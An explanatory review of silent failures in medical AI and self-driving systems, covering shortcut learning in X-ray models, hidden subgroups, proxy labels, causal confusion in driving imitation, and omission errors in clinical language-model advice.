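# Silent failures of machine learning in clinical decision support and autonomous driving

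## What counts as a silent failure?

Machine learning models are programs that developers fit to past examples instead of writing every rule by hand. A model fitted to enough hospital records can estimate how likely a new patient is to get worse, and one fitted to enough road footage can detect a cyclist at dusk. Hospitals use these models in clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians a risk score, an alert, an image reading or advice about a particular patient. Car companies use them to steer and brake vehicles. Both kinds of system make mistakes, and some of those mistakes look just like normal operation.

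A silent failure is a wrong or missing output that gives no sign of the error at the moment of use. Frozen screens, error messages and refusals, such as an image reader rejecting a blurred scan, are not silent because they show staff that they have no answer. These faults can still do harm through delay, but staff know to look elsewhere. Alert systems produce nothing most of the time, so when no alert appears, staff cannot tell whether the software has missed a patient or no patient needed an alert.

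*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* uses expert judgement, not measurement, to score each possible fault in a medical AI system for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. A hardware failure gets 1 for detection and a total of 5, while a model that is not robust gets 10 for detection and a total of 240, the highest in the table.

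How often a system fails is a separate question from whether anyone notices. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports well over 100 million driverless miles and a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. A system with that record can still make errors that nobody has noticed.

### Hidden from whom?

Researchers use the term "silent failure" in different ways. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call a failure silent when the classifier is wrong but assigns its output a high confidence score. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) call a failure silent when the automation gives the driver no explicit alert.

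An error can be silent under one definition and not the other. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier labels a melanoma benign with low confidence, and the screen shows only "benign". The low confidence was a warning, but the dermatologist never saw it. Now suppose an image-reading model labels an obvious fracture normal with near-certain confidence. The model's output contains no warning, but the radiologist sees the fracture at once.

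It therefore helps to ask separately whether the model produces any internal warning, whether anything looks odd to the user, and whether the organisation's records will later show the error. A failure is silent if nothing looks odd to the user, because what the user notices determines whether anyone acts on the wrong output. An internal warning matters because designers could have shown it to the user. The organisation's records determine how long a fault continues.

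Bungert and colleagues point out that a classifier can produce many silent failures even if it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives each of 100 lesions a 97% chance of being benign, about three will be malignant, and the scores can't be used to tell which.

Records of silent failures omit the ones nobody has found. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes models that read heart tracings and give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar recordings, such as those with misplaced electrodes. Many of these errors are noticed only as a gradual decline in the model's overall performance. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a language-model agent in daily use, sorts failures by how each one escaped notice. It includes only incidents that have been fully investigated, so it leaves out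 failures that are still silent. Hospital incident reports and vehicle recall filings also list only failures that somebody eventually found.

### From patient data to a clinical decision

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four working systems in one healthcare organisation, which show the usual ways that data leads to action. The first uses vital signs, recent laboratory values, medication orders and nursing notes to estimate the risk that an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Patients above a threshold go onto a list that the ward team reviews. The second uses similar data to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and raises a real-time alert that staff acknowledge or override. The third is a diagnostic model for outpatient clinics that displays its result without interrupting anyone. The fourth uses measurements that other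 software extracts from CT and MR scans, and places a 30-day risk estimate in the radiology reporting system.

Many image-reading models take the picture itself and return a category, such as benign or malignant. Language-model assistants take text, such as a question or a patient's chart, and generate an answer, a summary or a draft note. Their output isn't drawn from a fixed list of categories and often includes no number to compare with a threshold. A fabricated sentence can also read as smoothly as a true one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses the common term "hallucinations" for confident but incorrect outputs that rest on outdated or fabricated information.

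In all these designs, the software changes care only when a clinician reads the score, responds to the alert or relies on the text.

### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car's software must identify what is around the car, predict what other road users will do and choose a path. In Waymo's current design, one component combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into a set of objects. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A third component uses both outputs to predict how others will move and to generate the car's path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. This check can reject a path that runs through a detected pedestrian, but it can help when a pedestrian goes undetected only if it uses evidence that the first component did not lose.

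Designs differ in how much of this engineers can inspect. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's engineers can test that stage by itself by comparing the object list with what was in the scene. Tesla and Wayve say they use one network for the whole driving task. Tesla's head of AI has conceded that the company's older modular approach was much easier to debug. The article also argues that the companies exaggerate the contrast, since all three now train their networks end to end.

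SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard terms for how driving is divided between people and software, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation without limits on where it works). The level describes the feature in use, so one car can change levels during a trip. At Level 2, a supervised driving system, the software steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, handles whatever the software misses and stays responsible, a role the driver keeps even after they stop watching. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, a driverless system, the software does all the driving within set operating conditions and brings the car to a safe stop if necessary, without needing anyone on board to intervene.

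SAE International's standard distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, using the example that a person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. Level 2 requires the driver to monitor, while Level 3 requires only receptivity to requests from the system and to evident faults such as a burst tyre. At Level 3, therefore, no one is responsible for noticing an error that triggers no request and produces no evident fault.

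The standard also uses "system failure" narrowly. The term covers a broken camera, and in SAE's example the feature shows a malfunction message and switches itself off. It excludes brief lapses caused by a Level 2 feature's design limits, but Mole and colleagues give such a lapse as a realistic silent failure, in which the software loses the lane boundary and follows some other marking on the road.

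### Four invented cases

Suppose a model gives a ward patient a 3% risk of deterioration. Staff keep to routine checks, and that night the patient goes to intensive care. This is a silent failure because the system is meant to flag patients who are about to get worse, and it missed this one without any sign that the score was in doubt. The score may still have been accurate, since three in every 100 patients with an accurate score of 3% will deteriorate. Only data from a large group of similar patients can show whether the model was faulty or the patient was unlucky.

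A false sepsis alert wastes time when a nurse hurries to a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch, but the nurse can see that the alert was wrong. The same error becomes silent if the patient looks slightly unwell, a doctor starts antibiotics, and the patient recovers, because no one can say afterwards whether there was an infection. A sepsis diagnosis in the chart may even be counted as proof that the alert was right.

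A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and blocks the road. It may have reached what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot continue, or it may have mistaken an empty bag for a solid object. Either way, the failure can be serious, particularly if an ambulance is behind it, but it is visible.

Suppose a temporary stop sign is half hidden by a branch and a car's software does not detect it. The planned path is sensible given what the software has detected, and the car crosses an empty junction smoothly. In a driverless car, the software can fail to flag this error, and the passengers and the company can fail to notice it. In a supervised car, a driver who is looking will see the sign and feel that the car is not slowing down. Without such a driver, discovery may depend on somebody else's camera. NTSB's *Automated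 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, uses video to reconstruct how a vehicle passed a school bus in Austin without causing a crash.

### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

Measuring any of this requires a label, the recorded answer that developers use to train and judge a model. Labels only approximate the truth. For Kopanitsa's deterioration model, the label was transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, so a patient who got worse but stayed on the ward would count as not having deteriorated.

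Take 1,000 invented inpatients, of whom 50 deteriorate, and a model that flags everyone above a fixed risk threshold.

| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

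The ten missed patients are the most likely silent failures. They are among 865 unflagged patients, almost 99% of whom are fine. A nurse who takes the absence of a flag as reassurance will be right nearly every time, and will get no hint when she or he is wrong.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, so it does not depend on any one threshold. The table's 50 and 950 patients form 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model orders 85% of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

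AUROC depends only on the order of the risk scores, so it can miss errors in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If every risk score were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but fewer patients would cross the fixed threshold and more true cases would go unflagged. Kopanitsa found a milder version of this problem in the deterioration model's first six months of use. AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while the calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88.

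Distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used and the data the model now receives, is a common cause of such trouble. Guan and colleagues divide it by what changes, writing X for the inputs and Y for the answer:

- Covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of patients, as when a model built on elderly patients moves to a younger group.
- Label shift changes P(Y), how common the condition is, as in an outbreak.
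- Concept shift changes P(Y|X), so that the same readings now go with a different answer, for example after a new clinical guideline.

Label shift can make these figures misleading. If the invented model is moved to a ward where 100 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 80 true cases and 90 others, so positive predictive value rises from 30% to 47%. Staff would find the alerts more trustworthy, even though the number of missed patients has doubled from 10 to 20.

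### Speed, delay and who is there

A driving failure can cause harm within seconds. In one of the steering faults that Mole and colleagues simulated, the car would cross the lane edge 4.7 seconds after the fault began if the driver did nothing. The clinical models in Kopanitsa's study make predictions six hours to 30 days ahead, which usually leaves time for another blood test or a second opinion.

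US regulation takes that time into account. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, one condition is that the software lets clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA believes software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. FDA has not defined "time-critical".

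Hospitals tend to find out late whether a model's prediction was right. In Kopanitsa's study, the label (the confirmed outcome) typically took 24 to 72 hours for deterioration, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for the imaging model and 2 to 8 weeks for the diagnostic model. Some labels never arrive, because the patient moves to another hospital or nobody orders the test needed to check the prediction.

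People usually notice a collision at once. A near miss causes no injury or damage, so someone has to look for it. Waymo does this with software it calls the Critic, which searches driving logs for poor behaviour. The company builds the Critic and the driving software from the same underlying model, so both might fail to detect the same object.

The two settings also differ in who is nearby to notice a problem. Nurses, doctors and often relatives can notice a hospital patient's decline, whatever score the model gives. A supervised car has one driver, and a driverless car may carry only passengers or nobody. A driverless car can request remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice without driving. But as SAE International defines it, this assistance begins when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, so a car that has missed a sign without detecting any difficulty would not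 request it.

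## How can a model score well for the wrong reasons?

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. An X-ray classifier, for example, gives each image in a batch a probability of pneumonia. A formula called the loss converts the gap between that probability and the label into a penalty, which is heaviest for confident mistakes. The training software calculates which way to shift each internal number to lower the penalty, shifts them all slightly and moves on to the next batch. The penalty depends only on the probabilities and the labels, so after many thousands of rounds the model relies on whatever features of the images lowered it most, even if they are outside the lungs.

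Suppose half of a hospital's training images show pneumonia, and a metal marker appears in the corner of 90% of those images but only 10% of the others. A model that uses only the marker will be right 90% of the time. If using the faint shadows of pneumonia would make it right 80% of the time, training will favour the marker. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what developers want the model to recognise. The images developers hold back for testing have the same pattern of markers, so the test score is also 90%. At another hospital, where half of all images have the marker whatever the diagnosis, the model is right only half the time, but its output looks the same as before.

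Models usually combine shortcuts with genuine signs of disease. The test score doesn't show how much a model relies on each, which is one reason two models with equal scores can behave differently after release.

### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. The team trained a neural network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana, which supplied no training data.

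The pooled score was misleading even for the hospitals the model was trained on. The AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. AUROC is based on comparing patients who have pneumonia with patients who don't, and most pairs in the pooled test set matched a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient puts all of those pairs in the right order. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, ignoring the images, the AUROC was 0.861.

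They then built training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

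The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on data from its training hospitals, but its Indiana score was always lower than with balanced data. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is imprecise, but the gap between the two scores widened whichever hospital had the extra cases.

A separate network correctly identified which hospital an image came from for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated ward images from emergency department images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

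### COVID-19 models and the edges of the image

In 2020, many developers trained models to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from 408 COVID-19 images, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 NIH images. They trained another on two collections from one region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. They report that both models had AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from their own sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on each other's images.

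The team then edited images to find out what the models were using. They swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. With the infected patient's marker, the uninfected patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Very few of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the estimate.

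External validation (testing on data from places or times that the developers did not use) exposed these shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss others. For example, a network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray taken at any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both the old hospital and the new one, a model can use sex to raise its score at both, and external validation will miss the shortcut.

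These models probably harmed few patients. CLP Magazine quotes DeGrave as saying their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Better data also helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for shortcuts based on image sharpness and contrast, and found them in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

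### Subgroups hidden in an average

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around a lung, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist on the team looked through its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test set for drains and found them in 80% of pneumothorax cases. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

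Patients without drains need the model most, because a drain means someone has already diagnosed and treated the patient, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Zech and colleagues had warned that in an emergency department such a model might clear new patients because they had no drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecorded subgroups like these, which differ in appearance but share one label. The problem can arise without a shortcut. A hip-fracture model the team also examined had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but it found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases.

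Small subgroups have little effect on an average. Take 1,000 invented patients with a disease, of whom 950 look typical and 50 do not. If a model finds 92% of the typical cases and 40% of the others, its overall sensitivity is:

(0.95 × 92%) + (0.05 × 40%) = 89.4%

The model misses 30 of the 50 unusual cases, yet its overall sensitivity is less than three points below its sensitivity for typical patients. Even if it missed all 50, overall sensitivity would be 87.4%. A test with 100 diseased patients would include about five unusual ones and have a margin of error of about ±6 points, so it couldn't reliably detect the difference.

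Developers can compare scores by age, sex or any other attribute in the records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these comparisons cannot find failures tied to features that nobody recorded. As a partial remedy, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an algorithm to group pneumothorax images by how the model represented them internally. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with more errors and 84% in the group with fewer. The method didn't usefully split a set of bone X-rays.

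Even when records identify the groups, researchers can disagree about what a gap means. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues measured how often models gave a "no finding" result to patients who did have a finding (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, 2021). The rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, those patients would wait longer.

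Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that similar gaps can appear if disease rates differ between groups, or if the test labels contain more errors for some groups. Kale and Bajwa (2026) raise a related objection about case mix in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, and avoid the problem by testing every age and sex group on the same number of images with and without each finding. These objections make the cause of the gap uncertain, but they don't show that the models work equally well for everyone. If the labels miss more disease in one group, the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

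### Do current imaging models still take shortcuts?

Many newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them on pneumothorax. Five did better when the cases had drains, and the sixth detected pneumothorax poorly overall. They also found gaps between age groups and generally smaller ones by sex and race. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence that models use drains, because model confidence was higher for images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

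In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of one of those six models. Its AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This small gap does not show that the shortcut has gone, because the study also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. When everyone in a comparison has a drain, the drain can't help the model tell who has a pneumothorax. The drain labels were also unreliable. Three of the five "no drain" images that the team checked by eye contained a drain.

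*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes another example, a model that used pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads to decide whether a chest X-ray was abnormal. Both devices suggest that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

A model can also use one disease as a shortcut for another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays without any findings, then measured how existing models' scores changed for other diseases. The scores changed in every model. In the least affected one, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every condition tested, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of this may be due to the generator, which radiologists found often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. The team then trained a model on both real and edited images. It relied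 less on these shortcuts, and its AUROC in external tests improved for five of six conditions. However, it tended to score a second disease too low when one was already present, because each edited training image had only one disease added.

Microscope slides give away their origin too, since laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large models that turn slide images into lists of numbers, from which other developers build cancer classifiers. For each image, the team found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then calculated:

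robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre

Only one model scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier built on another model identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. When a classifier built on that model got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading image came from the patient's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. To correct this, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten models and tests them with data from 34 centres.

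A model that answers questions about images can use the wording of the question as a shortcut. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading general-purpose models from 2025 on six image benchmarks, three of them medical, without showing them the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The paper also describes a small text-only model trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, although some of the retained accuracy is lucky guessing and the results don't prove that a model ignores an X-ray when it has one.

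Kale and Bajwa tested five smaller, openly available models on seven chest findings. Two found none of 432 pneumothoraces, yet described in fluent detail the signs they said were absent. One averaged 97.6% confidence in its pneumothorax answers but was right half the time. The overall scores of these two models were close to chance, which would have warned a careful buyer. The overall score was more misleading for the study's most accurate model, which answered 70% of all questions correctly but found only 38% of pneumothoraces.

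### When the label is the wrong target

A model can use sensible features and predict its label accurately but still give the wrong advice, because the label is a proxy for something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

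The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing its scores with a separate measure of health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mix of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

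*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model from the 1990s that was meant to help decide which pneumonia patients could safely go home. Its developers trained it on records of which patients had died, and it learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. The records were accurate, but they showed what happened after treatment, and doctors needed to know what would happen without it. Sending these patients home based on the model's predictions would have denied them the care that lowered their risk. A sepsis model can have a similar problem if it treats an antibiotic order as a warning sign, since the order means that a doctor already suspects an infection.

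The team noticed the asthma rule because one of their models consisted of rules written in words. A neural network was more accurate but couldn't be read this way, so the team chose a simpler model because they feared the network had learned other patterns they couldn't see. Caruana and colleagues later built models in which the effect of each input can be plotted on a graph, so that doctors can find and correct such a rule.

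### Copying a driver without knowing the reason

Many driving models learn by imitation. Developers record what human drivers saw and did, then train a network to produce the same steering and braking from the same inputs. The recordings show each action but not the reason for it. Researchers call it "causal confusion" when a model learns to rely on something that accompanies an action instead of what caused the action.

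*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains why the light predicts braking. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, and the driver is still braking in the next moments of the recording, while the light is on.

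Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes for two seconds. The light is off in the first of these 20 frames and on in the other 19. A model that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in those 19 frames and fails only in the first, when the driver reacts to the hazard. When the model drives by itself, no driver turns on the light by braking, so the model never starts to brake.

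Even with the light removed from the picture, the model can get the same clue from the car's own motion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known versions of this problem. In the inertia problem, a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and may fail to start moving. In the copycat problem, a model that receives recent observations learns to repeat its last action.

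According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), models can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions, without any view of the road. Some tests compare the model's planned path with the one the human driver took over the next few seconds. On an open road, continuing at the same speed usually comes close to that path. Newer driving models can explain their decisions in words, but the same paper warns that standard driving scores cannot show whether these models improve through better reasoning or through another shortcut in the language.

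Engineers have tried several remedies. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to designs that pass the car's speed and motion straight to the planning stage, and proposes processing the scene in a separate branch. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists earlier approaches, including ChauffeurNet, which randomly hides the car's past motion during training so that the network cannot depend on it. Another approach trains the model in simulation and rewards it for the results of its driving. This exposes failures to brake, which training the model to match recordings does not.

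*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* argues that each version of the problem has so far needed its own fix. The general remedy, letting the model act and asking an expert what it should have done in the situations it reaches, is expensive. More recordings don't always help. In one robot-control design the paper analyses, the inputs include part of the correct answer, so copying it solves the training task perfectly however much data there is.

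Researchers also disagree about what causes these failures. Some attribute them to feedback, in which a small error takes the car somewhere that human drivers rarely went. The model has few examples to follow there, so it makes a larger error. The two explanations can both be true, and under either, a model may match recordings well and still drive badly. This research mostly concerns experimental models, so it doesn't show how often commercial cars make such errors.

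### When is a shortcut harmless?

Some shortcuts carry real information. A radiologist who sees that an X-ray came from a portable machine may reasonably suspect that the patient was too ill to travel to the radiology department. In Zech and colleagues' study, the hospital an X-ray came from was a useful clue to pneumonia as long as Mount Sinai had far more cases than NIH. A car's present speed is a good guide to its speed half a second later, and a planner that ignored it would drive badly. Removing every such feature would make some models less accurate in the places where people use them.

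This defence depends on the setting staying the same, and using the model can change the setting. The asthma rule could have helped a hospital forecast deaths while doctors went on treating asthma patients as before, and was dangerous only if doctors used it as a reason to treat those patients differently.

A shortcut can also be reliable but have little value. Zech and colleagues note that models built on common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". Hospitals everywhere use chest drains to treat pneumothorax, so a model that detects drains could pass external validation, but the patients it finds most easily are those whom doctors have already treated.

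## What do language-model assistants for clinicians get wrong without showing it?

A language-model assistant gives a clinician paragraphs of advice instead of a risk score, and its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones because the same process generates both. An answer can also be accurate but leave out the step the patient most needs. The advice can change when a doctor describes the same patient differently, whereas a typical risk model gives the same score whenever it receives the same readings.

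### Two kinds of error in one consultation

Suppose a family doctor asks an assistant how to treat a 70-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia and sore knees. The assistant recommends iron tablets, a repeat blood test in a month and ibuprofen for the knees.

The ibuprofen recommendation is an error of commission, meaning advice that could harm the patient if the doctor follows it. Ibuprofen can make the stomach or bowel bleed, and slow bleeding there may be why the man lacks iron. The answer also contains an error of omission, meaning it leaves out something the patient needs. It does not mention a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), although iron deficiency in a man of his age can be an early sign of bowel cancer.

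The doctor has a fair chance of catching the ibuprofen because it is on the screen, but nothing there hints at the omitted colonoscopy. The iron tablets may even bring the man's blood count back to normal, so next month's test makes the advice look right.

### How do graders decide that something is missing?

Graders can count omissions only if they have a list of what a good answer should contain. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides such lists for 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and the team merged duplicates, which left 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means omitting the action could harm the patient, and a rating of 3 or less means carrying it out could. An error counts as severe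 only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

When a model answers a case, other language models split the answer into separate actions and check them against the list. This automatic grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

The benchmark's main score combines precision, the share of the recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the physicians rate the anaemic man's repeat blood test as mild, the iron tablets and the ibuprofen as moderate, and the colonoscopy as severe:

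precision = (1 + 8) ÷ (1 + 8 + 8) = 53%

recall = (1 + 8) ÷ (1 + 8 + 24) = 27%

Without the weights, both figures would be 67%, and the missing colonoscopy would matter no more than a missing blood test.

This method can count too many omissions or too few. The grader is strict and often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would also leave out of a reply to a colleague. But if none of the eight models proposed an action, it is probably not on the list, so the grader cannot mark it as missing.

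### How often does the advice leave out something important?

In the benchmark's 2026 version, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly would have risked severe harm to the patient in about 3% to 25% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that, among general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate at 8.9% and Llama 4 Maverick the highest at 24.5%.

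Doing nothing for these patients would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was better than none. The rates also come from puzzling cases that a generalist had chosen to refer, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real care. They are more useful for showing what kind of error to expect. Wu and colleagues note that an incomplete answer, when trusted, looks the same as a comprehensive one.

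Errors of commission can also be hard to spot. In one case, a cancer patient had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure, but wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt "a reasonable approach" and listed premedication, a slower infusion and frequent checks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergist. Both answers gave a short assessment followed by an orderly plan, so only a reader who knew the guidance on such reactions could tell that Gemini's was dangerous.

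A model's omissions can also depend on the topic. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in each answer from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several time-critical scenarios but 4 on one about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky behaviour less dangerous). Claude Opus scored 1 on that same scenario. Some of these scores rest on a single response, so they are better evidence that models vary than of which model is safest.

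Having another model review the answer can help. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work.

### Why do exam scores miss this?

Medical exams often ask for the best answer from a list. If an examiner asks which test the anaemic man needs and lists colonoscopy among the options, the model only has to recognise the step that the assistant left out. It also loses no marks for failing to mention something the question did not ask about.

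Exam writers also usually tidy their cases, including the important facts and few distractions. NOHARM's cases retain many of the gaps and irrelevant details found in real referrals. Language models already score close to the maximum on traditional tests of medical knowledge, yet nearly all the models that Wu and colleagues tested had worse recall than precision, meaning they were better at recommending appropriate actions than at including all the necessary ones.

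### How much does the wording matter?

For each NOHARM case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model performed worse on the altered cases, though the clinical tools declined less than the general-purpose models. A doctor who asks only once cannot tell whether an irrelevant detail has changed the advice.

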